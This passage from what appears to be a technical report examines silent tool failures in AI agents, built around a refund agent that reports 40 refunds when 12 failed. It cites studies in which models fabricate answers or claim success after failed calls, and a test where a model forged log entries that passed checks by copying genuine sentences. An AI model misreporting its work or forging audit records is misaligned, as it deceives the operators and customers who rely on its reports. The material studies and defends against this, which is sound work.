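Microsoft sorted failed runs by their main visible problem. On average, 77.5 percent involved a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent didn't recover. Most of these may not have been outages, since a working tool also returns an error when, for example, an employee already has the access the agent tries to grant. Checking only the last response would miss an error that occurs early in a run and is followed by successful calls.

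One successful test is weak evidence about the next run, as the repeated attempts show. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 passed similar shares of their runs, 65.4 and 66.5 percent, but GPT-5.4 was less consistent on individual workflows. It passed all 20 attempts on 128 workflows, passed none on 45, and had mixed results on 334. Li and colleagues found that Opus passed all 20 attempts on 241 workflows, passed none on 106, and had mixed results on 160. A spot check of Opus would therefore usually be more informative than one of GPT-5.4.

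### How long a silent failure can last

Even rare failures add up over a long run. Suppose each call has a 0.5 percent chance of failing silently and the failures are independent. The chance of at least one in a run of 40 calls is

1 − (1 − 0.005)<sup>40</sup> ≈ 0.18

Huang and colleagues use the same kind of formula for data centres. If a request fans out to *m* servers through a network with *n* core switches, the chance that it crosses a particular switch is 1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)<sup>*m*</sup>. With four switches and ten servers, the chance is 94 percent, so one faulty switch can delay almost every request.

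Suppose the shop checks a random 2 percent of its runs, and checking a bad run always reveals the silent failure. Each bad run then has a 1 in 50 chance of being caught, so it takes an average of 50 bad runs to catch one. Half the time it takes 35 or fewer, but about one time in ten it takes more than 113. If the checks caught only half of the bad runs they covered, the average would double to 100.

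Independence is a poor assumption for outages, which make many calls fail together. Over 60 nights, the shop makes 2,400 calls, and a failure rate of 0.5 percent means 12 missing refunds. They could be spread over many nights or all fall in one outage:

| | Independent failures | One outage every 60 nights |
|---|---|---|
| Missing refunds in 60 nights | 12 | 12 |
| Nights with at least one missing refund | about 11 | 1 |
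| Average wait until a check catches a bad run | about 275 nights | about 3,000 nights |
| Average number of missing refunds by then | about 55 | 600 |
| Money owed by then | $2,750 | $30,000 |

Clustering makes bad runs rarer but more damaging, and random checks take longer to find one. In practice, customers would complain long before 3,000 nights had passed. Operators would then learn of the failure from customers instead of from monitoring, as in the Azure incidents with the lost network connections.

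Checking every run just after a known outage would work much better than checking at random, but the shop has to know about the outage. A status notice may arrive late, and a two-minute failure may never get one.

### How one bad result spreads

While a silent failure goes unnoticed, other steps use its results. After call 13, the agent's context contains an apparent success, which the model may repeat in its final report. A second program could then enter $2,000 in the accounts, and a third could email all 40 customers that their money is on the way. If the agent also marks the 40 orders as refunded, the next night's run skips them and misses the easiest chance to fix the mistake.

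Each of these steps works correctly on the information it has, so its signals are normal too. By the time a customer complains, the shop has to issue the refund, correct the accounts and explain the email. A crash at call 13 would have prevented all of this, because the other programs would have had no closing report to use.

Huang and colleagues describe a similar chain in Azure's storage service. A data server was running out of space, but a reporting bug hid this from the manager that decides where to store data. The manager kept sending it data, and the server crashed, restarted and received more. Eventually another component took the server out of service, which put more pressure on the remaining servers until they failed in the same way. The automatic recovery made things worse because it relied on a false health report.

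Evidence also becomes harder to interpret as a failure spreads. In Azure, the storage, network and computing teams sometimes blamed one another because nobody had clear evidence of the original fault. An agent's owner can have the same trouble working out whether a fault began with the model's developer, the protocol server's developer or the payments company.

### Why people stop checking

A person could catch some of these failures by comparing the agent's report with the payments company's records, but a run of accurate reports gives people reason to stop checking. If one nightly report in 60 is false, as in the outage example, a manager who carefully checks every report for 30 nights has a 60 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. The manager might then sensibly check less often, even though the agent is no more reliable than before.

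The false report also has the same format and confident tone as the true ones, and its total is plausible. A manager who reads only the closing message has less information than Advani's judge models, which read whole transcripts and still did little better than guessing. People may judge better than those models, but they can't find a missing refund in a message that doesn't mention it.

Thorough checking also removes much of the benefit of using an agent. If someone has to look up all 40 refunds every morning, the shop has saved little work, so its staff face steady pressure to trust the summary.

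More alerts don't necessarily help. AgentKit Works recounts a day on which its monitoring sent five alerts, four of them wrong. The next day, a real failure triggered an alert that looked the same and was ignored. Kraishan points out that automation researchers distinguish failing to notice a malfunction from failing to respond to one. An alert helps people notice a failure, but they respond only if past alerts have usually been right.

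## Making the failure explicit to the model

For calls 13 to 24, the shop's model received an "ok" with little sign of a failure. Software between the tool and the model could have tested each result first and replaced the bad ones with an error. Models report signalled failures far more reliably than unsignalled ones. The protocol server is the best place for these tests because its developer knows what a good answer looks like, but a shop that depends on someone else's server can run them in its own harness.

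### Checks on fields, totals and age

The simplest check looks for fields that every real success has. A real refund has a refund ID, so call 13, which returned only a status, fails the check. If the provider also returns the order number and the amount, the harness should compare them with the request. Otherwise, an ID for a different order would pass.

The harness still can't determine whether the customer got the money, because the provider may have queued the request. An error message that reported the refund as failed could lead the agent to pay twice. The replacement text has to present the outcome as unknown, for example: "Refund for order 13 not confirmed. The payments service returned no refund ID."

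When a tool returns a list, the harness can compare the number of rows with the total the service reports. If the provider reports 28 refunds and the shop's morning check receives 25, the harness can flag three missing rows. Dip and colleagues also check that no record appears twice and that every record meets the conditions of the request. If a service doesn't report a total, the harness can request one in a separate query.

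A bare count has no rows to inspect, so Dip and colleagues test it with extra queries. Suppose an agent asks how many products are blue and in stock. The blue products in stock plus the blue products out of stock must equal all the blue products:

*N*(blue, in stock) + *N*(blue, not in stock) = *N*(blue)

A working service might return 60, 30 and 90. A service that ignores the stock condition returns 90 each time. The check then fails because 90 + 90 is not 90, although none of the answers would have revealed the fault on its own.

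Data needs a timestamp and an age limit. In a *Data Facts* (2026) experiment, agents that accepted data of any age made a wrong decision on 37.6 percent of queries. When they rejected data older than a set limit, the rate fell to 8.8 percent, and the remaining errors came from data that had changed within the limit. The shop would need a very short limit because its agent issues a refund every 10 seconds. A minute-old copy of the refund list could lack the last six refunds.

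Showing the model a timestamp is a weaker safeguard than enforcing an age limit in code. *TRAP* (2026) tested agents by feeding them old tool results. The agent acted on very stale data in all ten trials when the result didn't show its age, and in six of ten when it did.

### Marking what is missing

The harness should sometimes pass on an incomplete result, because 25 correct refunds, for example, are still useful. The result then needs a completeness marker showing how much is present and how much is missing.

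*Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) tested such markers using a historical archive's search tool. The tool fetched at most 20 documents and began its output with "Found 20 document(s)", even for a year with 4,772 matches. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered questions from the same results, both with this incomplete wording and with wording that stated the limits.

| What the original wording left out | Answers that overclaimed, original wording | With the limits stated |
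|---|---|---|
| The search covered only part of a document | 100% | 8% |
| The list was cut short | 62% | 0% |
| The page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Which numbering system an ID belonged to | 100% | 94% |

The new wording also changed the verdicts of models that checked the answers. For the first three problems, these models accepted a false answer in 90 of 90 cases under the original wording and in none under the new one. But the new wording mixed facts with instructions, such as not to tell the user that a term was absent, so the experiment can't show the effect of the facts alone. The last row suggests that labels aren't reliable, because the models kept presenting document numbers as scan numbers. Jeffries concludes that software has to enforce that distinction.

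A harness can also create partial data itself. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes one with a 6,000-character cap on tool results. The harness truncated 3,827 of 11,189 results, and all 3,827 came out broken. Cutting between rows would keep the remaining rows intact, but the model would still need a marker to know that others were missing.

Including advice in the marker may also help. In coding-agent runs that *TurnCost* (2026) analysed, when a truncation notice explained how to narrow the query, the agent's next action did so 76.9 percent of the time, compared with 44.0 percent after a notice without advice. There were only 50 notices without advice, and the two kinds may have appeared in different situations.

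### "No matches" and "could not look"

The shop's refund lookup returned an empty list during outages as well as when it found nothing. Its developer could fix this by deleting the `catch` block so that the failure reaches the client as an error. When a search finishes and finds nothing, the lookup could then return a message saying so.

An operator who can't change the server can check an empty result by running a query that must return something. If order 12 is known to have a refund but the lookup returns an empty list for it, then an empty list for order 13 is no evidence about whether that order has a refund.

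Li and colleagues, in their SilentProbe study of commercial services, recommend repeating an empty query without its filter. This can expose a service that returns nothing for any query, but it can't show whether the service understood the filter, because the unfiltered query returns rows either way. It also creates a risk. One agent in the study dropped a filter and received 42,619,384 rows, which it could have mistaken for the filtered result.

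Listing the accepted filter values in the tool's input schema was a better remedy for unrecognised values. With the list in place, silent failures on one filter fell from 88 of 88 calls to 0 of 89.

A search engine poses a harder problem because it returns the closest passages it has, even if none of them answers the question. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) removed the articles that held the answers from a Wikipedia index. With the ordinary search tool, two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 24.4 percent of the time. They declined 83.7 percent of the time when the tool instead reported that it had found nothing reliable, but only 29.2 percent of the time when it returned the irrelevant passages with a warning above them.

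The refusal barely changed how often Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 declined to answer, which was 3.2 percent of cases instead of 1.4. They answered from memory and were often right, which is possible for Wikipedia facts but not for last night's refund IDs. The main experiment also used a perfect detector, since the experimenters knew which articles they had deleted. The strictest realistic detector they tried, a model that judged the passages, wrongly refused 28 to 36 percent of the questions the index could answer. The shop's check for a refund ID is much easier to get right.

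### Has anyone tested the whole approach?

Sethi and colleagues found no dishonest answers after explicit errors under their deployment prompt, which suggests that converting silent failures into errors should help, but they leave that test to future work. Kaynar and colleagues came closer to testing it with their payload swap, in which replacing partial data with a denial more than halved fabrication. However, they knew which results to replace because they had damaged the data themselves, while a real harness would have to detect the damaged results first.

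Dip and colleagues have run the most direct test so far. Their system, SilentGuard, applies the count check to every result, repeats a call that fails, and withholds the value if it fails again. Seven open-weight models worked on their catalogue tasks:

| What the harness did with a suspect count | Wrong answers with a fault | Range across models | Correct answers without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
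| No check | 74.0% | 32–87% | 84.9% |
| Attached a warning | 70.1% | 19–87% | 86.3% |
| Attached a warning and allowed "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0–59% | 83.5% |
| Withheld the count | 1.7% | 0–3.7% | 84.9% |

When warned, the models lowered their stated confidence to 0.43, from 1.00 on fault-free runs. Yet in an earlier version of the test, they still reported the suspect count in 64.4 percent of warned runs. Withholding the value worked because it left them no count to report. On three GPT-5.6 models, SilentGuard cut wrong answers from 70.2 percent to 0.5 percent.

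SilentGuard mostly makes agents decline to answer and seldom helps them find the right count. If a quarter of tasks had a fault, the open-weight models would answer 67 percent of all tasks, and 3.3 percent of those answers would be wrong. SilentGuard also works less well on faults that its checks don't target, where wrong answers fell from 61.1 to 24.5 percent. The test covers only tasks that read data. For tasks that change data, Dip and colleagues propose reading the record back afterwards, but they didn't test this.

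Their rule for choosing between a warning and withholding bears on call 13. If a harness has learned a pattern from *n* good results, they estimate its false-alarm rate as

1 / (*n* + 2)

and withhold a value only if that rate is at most 1 percent, which takes 98 good results. By call 13, the shop's harness would have seen 12 refunds with IDs. The estimate would be 1/14, or about 7 percent, so it would only attach a warning. After three normal nights it would have enough examples to withhold the "ok". A developer who knows that every refund has an ID can write the rule by hand and enforce it from the first call.

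### What the prompt can do

Developers often build agents with a framework, a library that supplies the agent loop and a standard system prompt. Sethi and colleagues audited nine frameworks and found that none included instructions for the model on handling a tool error or an unusable result. They ran three of the prompts on their benchmark of failed lookups, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. The dishonest rate was 24.67 percent with CrewAI's prompt, 13.41 percent with LlamaIndex's and 12.06 percent with smolagents'. CrewAI's prompt had the strongest requirement to give a final answer. The comparison is rough because they tested the CrewAI and LlamaIndex prompts in a simpler, single-turn setup. They also used only the frameworks' prompts, so the frameworks' own error handling could change the figures.

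They then tried three changes to their deployment prompt, which told the model to rely on the tool's value. Two asked the model to check that the payload held the requested information. The third required the model to write either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` on a line before the answer. It also told the model to write FAILED for any unusable result and named the main kinds, such as errors, nulls, redacted values and garbled text.

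| Change to the prompt | Dishonest rate | Items that improved | Items that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.10% | – | – |
| Added an instruction to verify | 6.54% | 67 | 15 |
| Replaced the instruction to rely on the tool with one to verify | 4.51% | 73 | 7 |
| Added the status line | 0.87% | 92 | 1 |

Sethi and colleagues attribute the status line's effect to its naming a state the model can be in instead of answering. A model told only to verify a value may find it unusable but still be instructed to answer, with no approved alternative. Dip and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their warnings had little effect until the prompt also allowed "cannot be determined".

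The status line also requires the model to write FAILED before it starts on an answer, so any answer it then gives would contradict its own first line. The list of failures closely matches the kinds of payload in the benchmark, so part of the gain may come from telling the model what to look for. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

Sethi and colleagues also added the line to the three framework prompts, where it helped less. Dishonest rates fell to 3.56 percent for LlamaIndex and 5.81 percent for smolagents. CrewAI's rate fell from 28.29 to 6.09 percent on the half of the domains held back for the final test.

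In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested a longer form in which the model had to fill in its status, evidence, limitation and next action. They used six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and 100 tasks that each showed the model a failed tool call. False claims of success fell from 22.8 percent to 9.3 percent with a general instruction to be transparent, and to 0.8 percent with the form. Without extra instructions, the first three models tested made false claims mostly when the user demanded a choice or asked them to conceal the failure, and very rarely when the request was neutral. An explicit error is therefore less effective at preventing false claims when the user pushes for an answer.

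### The status line as a detector

Because the line has a fixed form, the harness can find it with a text search and trigger an alert or a retry for any answer marked FAILED. In Sethi and colleagues' tests, at least 99.69 percent of responses marked FAILED were honest reports. Of the responses without the line, 45.8 to 49.1 percent were fabrications, so the harness should treat a missing line as a warning too.

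An OK is much weaker evidence, because the model fills in the line from the same payload that may have misled it. Half a set of revenue rows looks usable, and in the refund run, the model could easily read "ok" as a successful refund and write OK itself. A single line at the end of the run would also be too coarse for 40 calls, so the harness would need one for each refund.

A response that correctly reports the status FAILED can still contain false statements. Sethi and colleagues saw responses that gave the right status and then a false reason for the failure.

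The rate of false alarms is unknown, because every payload in their benchmark was unusable. A model that always wrote FAILED would have got a perfect score. Zhu, Xie and colleagues' tasks have the same gap. Before adopting either format, a developer should test it on working tools and count how often the model rejects good data.

### Prompts that helped less

Kaynar and colleagues added a short clause telling agents to report unavailable data and never to fabricate a value. Overall fabrication fell from 17.3 to 13.7 percent, with almost no change in correct answers. The clause helped most when the tool had returned an explicit error:

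| Fault | Fabricated without the clause | Fabricated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission denied | 15% | 6% |
| Login required | 13% | 7% |
| Network error | 14% | 10% |
| Partial data | 38% | 40% |

An agent that believes it has all the rows can follow the clause perfectly and still report the wrong total.

Kraishan tried a more specific instruction, asking two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. Detection rose by 0.6 points in the ordinary version and 2.5 points in the reasoning version, and both changes could easily be due to chance. Detection of corrupted values fell from 60.6 to 59.6 percent. The study tested a one-sentence instruction on one model family, so it doesn't rule out that other instructions could work better.

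These results are compatible with the success of the status line. Most of Sethi and colleagues' payloads were visibly unusable, and the model mainly needed a permitted way to report that. Kraishan's corrupted numbers and Kaynar and colleagues' data with missing rows looked normal, so the agent had to detect the problem before it could follow any rule about reporting it. Checks in the harness can provide evidence of such problems. In Dip and colleagues' tests, a prompt urging caution without such evidence left 73.3 percent of answers wrong, compared with 74.0 percent with no guard.

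### Error messages written for the wrong reader

Once a failure is explicit, the wording of the error message affects what the agent does next. Many protocol servers pass on messages written for human developers, who can do things that an agent limited to its tools cannot, such as open a terminal, edit a configuration file or wait a minute.

In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) collected 3,001 error messages from 150 widely used MCP servers. Of these, 949 suggested a next step, and about half of those steps depended on information the server didn't have access to, such as whether the caller had a terminal. For credential errors, 62 of 67 suggested steps involved a terminal command, a configuration change or a web page. For rate limits, which cap how often a client may call, 20 of 30 suggested steps were to wait and retry, and none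 of them specified which call to repeat.

They then made calls fail in simulated multi-step tasks and compared different error texts from the same starting point. In one set of 24 scenarios, the agent's login had expired, and it could recover by calling a login tool with credentials it had used earlier. The table gives the share of runs that recovered:

| Model | Cause of the error only | Cause and a terminal command | Loss in points | Cause and the login tool's name |
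|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 58% | 18 | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 57% | 35 | 89% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 85% | 46% | 39 | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75% | 6% | 69 | 75% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83% | 57% | 26 | 88% |
| Average | 82% | 45% | 37 | 84% |

GPT-6 Astra, the largest GPT-6 model, nearly always stopped when the message suggested a command it couldn't run, even though the login tool was on its tool list. Xu and Wu suggest that newer models take written instructions more literally, which matches OpenAI's guidance for Astra. But all five models they tested were from OpenAI, so the pattern could reflect how the company trained them more than how capable they are.

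The study measures whether agents recover, so a model that stops can do badly even if it reports the failure honestly. In 48 of Astra's 68 unrepaired runs, its final message left the repair to the user, for instance by asking them to sign in. These failures were unnecessary, but the user could see them.

Xu and Wu tested one remedy for server developers and one for agent developers. A server's developer can name one of the server's own tools in the message, which raised average recovery from 45 to 84 percent. An agent's developer, who usually can't edit the server, can have a cheap model delete the suggested step from the message before the agent reads it, which raised recovery to 82 percent.

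However, deleting steps is a poor general rule. When agents hit a rate limit, they recovered in 5 percent of runs if the message gave only the cause, 6 percent if it included "Wait before retrying." and 88 percent if it named the call to repeat. Even when the message was only "Operation failed.", they recovered in 59 percent of runs, apparently because they tried again. The simulated limit cleared immediately, so agents would probably recover less often with a real service that enforces a wait.

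### What a useful error message contains

For call 13, these findings support a message with four parts:

| Part | Text for call 13 |
|---|---|
| What failed | The $50 refund for order 13 is not confirmed. |
| Why | The payments service returned no refund ID. |
| What is known about the effect | The refund may or may not have gone through. |
| What the agent can do | Call `find_refunds` for order 13. If that fails too, report the refund as unconfirmed. |

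The harness should set the error flag and leave out the original "ok", since models tend to use whatever value they can see. The last part names a tool the agent has and gives the agent an approved way to stop. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a research agent whose tool layer follows a similar rule. Every refusal has a code for the type of failure, and its text must name a way forward.

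When the agent supplies a bad input, the error message should also list the accepted values. The schema checker in Li and colleagues' study listed them in all 113 of its rejections, while the 14 rejections from the services indicated only that the input was invalid.

Xu and Wu's advice to name the call to repeat needs an exception for refunds. A rejected call that never reached the provider is safe to repeat, but call 13 may already have paid the customer, so the message directs the agent to look up the refund first. The lookup must also report its own failures. If it still returns an empty list whenever the provider is down, the agent will treat order 13 as unrefunded and may pay it twice.

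## Audit trails that test the agent's claims

The shop's agent ends its run by reporting 40 refunds and $2,000 paid. Better error messages make such a report more likely to be true, but the model still writes it, and nothing in the agent loop checks it against what happened. The harness can make that check possible by keeping an audit trail, a record of calls, results and effects that the model does not write.

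tianpan.co's *Silent Success*, a practitioner's post, proposes storing two fields for every turn: `turn_claim`, for what the agent said it did, and `turn_effect`, for what the tool's response reported. If the two differ, the system raises an alert. This would catch a model that received a 503 error, HTTP's code for an unavailable service, and still wrote that the refund had gone through. The post also recommends that any tool that changes data return fixed fields, such as a status and the ID of the changed record, instead of a sentence. The harness should then refuse to close a turn while the model has left an error unacknowledged.

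But the post treats the tool's response as the authoritative record, and for call 13 that response was "ok", which matches the agent's claim, so there is no alert. A log of such responses contains the protocol server's mistake twelve times. It is still better evidence than the closing message, because it shows that the agent made the calls and what responses it received. The payments company's records would show whether the customers got their money.

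### What to record for each call

The harness needs to store enough about each call for someone to match it with those outside records later. For call 13, the entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry for call 13 | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Run ID and call ID | Run 412, call 13 | Which call a claim refers to |
| Trace ID | A 32-character code | The same call in other systems' logs |
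| Tool and server version | `issue_refund`, version 2.3 | A change in behaviour after an update |
| Arguments | Order 13, $50, idempotency key | Whether the agent requested the right action |
| Start and end times | 02:02:00.0 to 02:02:00.4 | Whether the call fell within a known outage |
| Transport status | HTTP 200 | A failure to reach the protocol server |
| Protocol outcome | Result, "complete" | A protocol error, or no answer at all |
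| `isError` | False, set by the server | A failure that the server reported |
| Payload size and hash | 16 bytes, plus the hash | An empty, shortened or repeated answer |
| Retries | 0 | A possible duplicate action |
| Receipt | None | Whether the service confirmed the action |

The receipt is the service's own identifier for the completed action, in this case the refund ID.

The harness should generate its own call IDs. The Model Context Protocol specification lets a client reuse a request ID once the earlier request has received its response, so the same ID could appear twice in one night. The harness should also treat server versions with care, because servers report their own names and versions and the protocol doesn't verify them.

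A missing `isError` field counts as false, so the log should show whether the server set the field to false or left it out. It should also record where each error came from, so that a client timeout is not mistaken for an error message from the server.

Arguments matter because a log with 40 entries for "refund issued" and no order numbers can't be matched to specific orders. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) finds this gap in AIMS, a draft internet standard for authorising agents. The draft's minimum audit fields include the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email.

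A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and in practice any change to the data changes the hash. Storing it lets the shop later prove which payload it received without keeping customer data in the log. In the refund run, the hashes also expose the outage, because the 28 real refunds each have a different refund ID and so a different hash, while the twelve "ok" payloads all have the same one. This works only if the harness hashes the payload alone, since the message around it contains a request ID that changes with every call.

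The log also needs an entry for any call that the harness blocks, for instance because a circuit breaker has cut off a failing service. Otherwise, a refund that the harness blocked looks the same in the log as one the agent never tried to issue.

### Following one call through several logs

The harness, the protocol server and the payments company each keep logs, and an investigator needs some way to find the same refund in all of them. Since its July 2026 revision, the MCP specification has reserved a field for this, called `traceparent`, in each request's metadata. The specification gives this example value:

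`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

The value follows a web standard, W3C Trace Context. It contains a version number, an ID for the whole chain of requests, an ID for the step that sent this request, and a flag for whether the sender is recording the chain. If the protocol server copies the chain ID into its own log, a search for that ID finds both sides' records of call 13.

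The field is optional, though support is spreading. SEP-414, the Model Context Protocol proposal for the change, notes that the C# development kit and other software already used the field. According to Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, the official Python package passes the field on automatically from version 2.

The trace ID appears in the payments company's records only if the protocol server forwards it and the company stores it. The order number and idempotency key are more dependable links because they are part of the refund request.

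Many developers record such traces with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting data about running software. It represents each step as a span with a start time, an end time and attributes. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* includes an operation called `execute_tool` and requires an `error.type` attribute on a span if the operation ended in an error.

For MCP calls, `error.type` holds the error code if there was a protocol error, or `tool_error` if the server set `isError` to true. A correct implementation therefore records any failure the server signals, even when the HTTP status is 200. But in a GitHub issue, strawgate reported that FastMCP, a library for building MCP servers, didn't set `error.type` at all. The monitoring company OpenObserve points out that the MCP conventions are still experimental, so attribute names may change.

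Even a perfect implementation would record call 13 as a success, because nothing flagged it as an error. Receipts take a different form in every service, so the shop has to add that attribute itself. Tracing systems often keep only a sample of traces to save storage, but the audit trail has to keep every call. If the shop's system kept one run in ten, it would have no trace for nine nights out of ten.

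### What a hash chain proves

A log is weak evidence if someone can edit it unnoticed. A hash chain makes edits detectable by including each entry's hash in the calculation of the next:

*h*<sub>*i*</sub> = SHA-256(*h*<sub>*i*−1</sub> ‖ *i* ‖ *r*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Here *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is entry number *i* in a fixed format, *h*<sub>*i*−1</sub> is the previous entry's hash, ‖ means joining the pieces, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. The chain begins with a fixed value *h*<sub>0</sub>. *aiAuthZ* (2026) uses this construction in a system for authorising agents' actions. The system's checker recalculates the chain from the start and reports the first gap in the numbering, wrong previous hash or altered entry.

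Suppose someone edits entry 13 the next morning to add a refund ID. The entry no longer matches *h*<sub>13</sub>. If they recalculate *h*<sub>13</sub>, entry 14 contains the wrong previous hash. To hide the edit, they have to recalculate every hash from 13 to 40, which takes a computer a fraction of a second.

If someone can rewrite the whole log, the chain therefore protects against them only if a copy of the latest hash is stored where they can't change it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise argues that logs an operator keeps in its own systems may reveal tampering but still require readers to trust the operator.

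With an outside copy of the hash, the chain proves that the entries haven't changed since someone made that copy, but not that they were true to begin with. The false "ok" from call 13 fits into the chain as well as any real receipt.

The chain also can't prove that the log is complete. Zhao shows this by comparing two histories with identical logs. In one, every action followed the rules. In the other, the agent also took a forbidden action and left it out of the log. The chain verifies in both, so anyone who reads only the log must reach the same verdict on both, and a verdict that the agent followed the rules would be wrong for the second.

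Article 12 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging of events throughout their lifetime, including events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring operation. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that the article doesn't require cryptographic protection against tampering. Under the July 2026 amendment (EUR-Lex), the logging duty applies from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems covered by the product laws in Annex I.

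### A record from outside the harness

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a harness's own log can be trusted. They gave aider, a coding agent, a hash chain and made it write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

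Harnesses can accidentally leave gaps in the audit trail. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, rejected certain replies from the model, such as those with several tool calls at once, and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. This affected 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5, yet each log looked complete.

Dai and colleagues' remedy was a second log, called a ledger, written by software outside the harness. It recorded the traffic to and from the model, the processes that ran and the files that changed. They then compared the ledger with the harness's own log. An item found only in the ledger was an omission, and one found only in the harness's log was an invention or a change. With rules fixed before the runs, the comparison found 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

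Reading the log carefully was much less effective. On a different set of runs, Claude Sonnet 5 read single logs without the ledger and flagged 49 percent of the altered logs and 5 percent of the clean ones. Panels of three people flagged 37 percent of the altered logs and 10 percent of the clean ones.

One of their experiments closely resembles the refund run. Software changed a failing test result to a passing one before it reached either the model or the harness's log. Comparing the log with the traffic to the model revealed nothing, because both contained the same false result. But the ledger also held the test process's exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs with a failing result to hide and raised no false alarms in 14 control runs.

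Call 13's "ok" reached the log the same way it reached the model. The shop can't log an exit code for a refund, because the payments company processes refunds on its own computers. The closest equivalent is that company's list of refunds.

### Reconciling 40 claims with 28 receipts

Zhao argues that an auditor should fix the exact claim, its scope, the deciding records and the decision rule before looking at any evidence. For the shop, the claim could be that each of the 40 orders on last night's list received exactly one $50 refund. The deciding record is the payments company's list of refunds for that night. The harness can then check the run in four steps:

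1. Extract each claim. The agent reported only a count and a total, so the harness uses the order list to expand them into 40 separate claims. It would be safer to make the agent report each order on its own line with the amount and refund ID, so that software can read the claims without a model to interpret them.
2. Match each claim to a call with the same order number and amount. A claim without a call means that the agent never attempted the refund.
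3. Match each call to a receipt. The refund ID must belong to the right order, and each ID can support only one claim.
4. Read the payments company's records to test the postcondition, the fact that must hold if the action took effect. Here, it is that a completed $50 refund exists for the order.

| Step | Refunds found | Money | Unaccounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in the report | 40 | $2,000 | – |
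| Calls answered without an error | 40 | $2,000 | None |
| Receipts | 28 | $1,400 | 12 refunds, $600 |
| Refunds in the company's records | 28 | $1,400 | 12 refunds, $600 |

A check that looked only at the calls would pass the run. Receipts are missing for 12 refunds totaling $600, but those customers may still have been paid, because a refund can go through even if its receipt gets lost. The company's records show which refunds went through, so the harness can correct the report to 28 refunds issued, 12 not issued and $600 still owed.

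Limiting each receipt to one claim keeps an agent from reusing a genuine receipt to support a false claim. Dai and colleagues gave a model their comparison rules and asked it to add false entries that would pass. Newly written text always failed, but all 35 attempts that copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log succeeded. After they limited each ledger item to supporting one entry, all 50 further attempts failed. In the shop, if a protocol server returned order 12's cached receipt for order 13, the receipt would pass a check that confirmed only that the refund ID was real.

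Zhao also recommends reconciling in the other direction. The harness starts from the company's list and looks for a call and a claim behind each refund. This finds customers who were paid twice and refunds for orders that weren't on the list. Checking only that every claim had a refund would miss both.

An audit can find that the records support the claim, contradict it or leave it undecidable. A single missing refund contradicts the shop's claim, but only if the company's list is complete. In one of Zhao's examples, an agent sent an email that needed prior approval, and no surviving record showed an approval. But the approval server's log for that hour had been lost, so the right verdict was undecidable. The same applies if the shop receives only the first page of the refund list, because an order missing from that page may be on the next.

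### Delayed effects and the cost of checking

Some effects take time to appear. If the payments company queues refunds, a lookup one second after the call may find nothing, and an agent that treats this as a failure may issue a second refund. The harness therefore needs a "pending" status and a deadline, and it should alert a person if the refund hasn't appeared by then. A refund can also appear and later fail at the customer's bank, so the postcondition should test whether the refund was completed, not only whether a record exists.

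Reading back every refund would add 40 calls to the shop's 40. Listing all the refunds at the end of the run takes two calls at 25 refunds a page, but it reveals the outage only after the agent has worked through every order. A sensible compromise is to look up a refund immediately only if its receipt is missing, and to fetch the full list at the end. That adds 14 calls, or a few more if the early lookups also fail and the harness repeats them. The harness can make these calls itself, without using the model's tokens.

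Other effects are harder to read back. An agent can't look in a customer's inbox to confirm that an email arrived. Zhao's example uses the log of the mail gateway, a server that every outgoing email must pass through. That log can prove that the email left the company, but not that anyone received it.

### When the check uses the broken service

If the read-back goes through the same protocol server as the refunds, one fault can affect both. How it misleads the shop depends on what the server does when the payments company is down:

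| The lookup returns | What the check concludes |
|---|---|
| An empty list | Real refunds are missing, so the agent may pay again |
| A copy from before the run | All 40 refunds are missing |
| The server's own list of requests it answered with "ok" | All 40 refunds went through |

The last case is the most dangerous because the check appears to confirm the false report. Matching logs are good evidence only if they come from different sources.

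To avoid this, the harness can query the payments company directly with read-only credentials, or compare the run with the company's daily statement. If the company's systems are down, both checks may have to wait, and the harness should mark the refunds as unconfirmed until it can do one of them.

Dai and colleagues used an outside record to check their own ledger, since whoever runs a ledger could rewrite it. They retrieved the model provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and all matched the ledger exactly. The shop could similarly check the payments company against a bank statement.

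### The Monitor: checking answers against tool outputs

A harness can also check an agent's answer before the user receives it. Kaynar and colleagues tested such a system, the Monitor, in the sandbox they had built to study broken tools. The Monitor combines ordinary code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the four agents it supervised.

The Monitor starts supervising the agent during a run only after an error appears. It then reviews every step and can add an instruction to the agent's next turn, up to five times per run. For example, it may tell the agent to stop repeating a call that will never succeed and look for another source.

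When the agent submits its final answer, the Monitor checks it in up to four stages:

| Stage | Run by | What it does |
|---|---|---|
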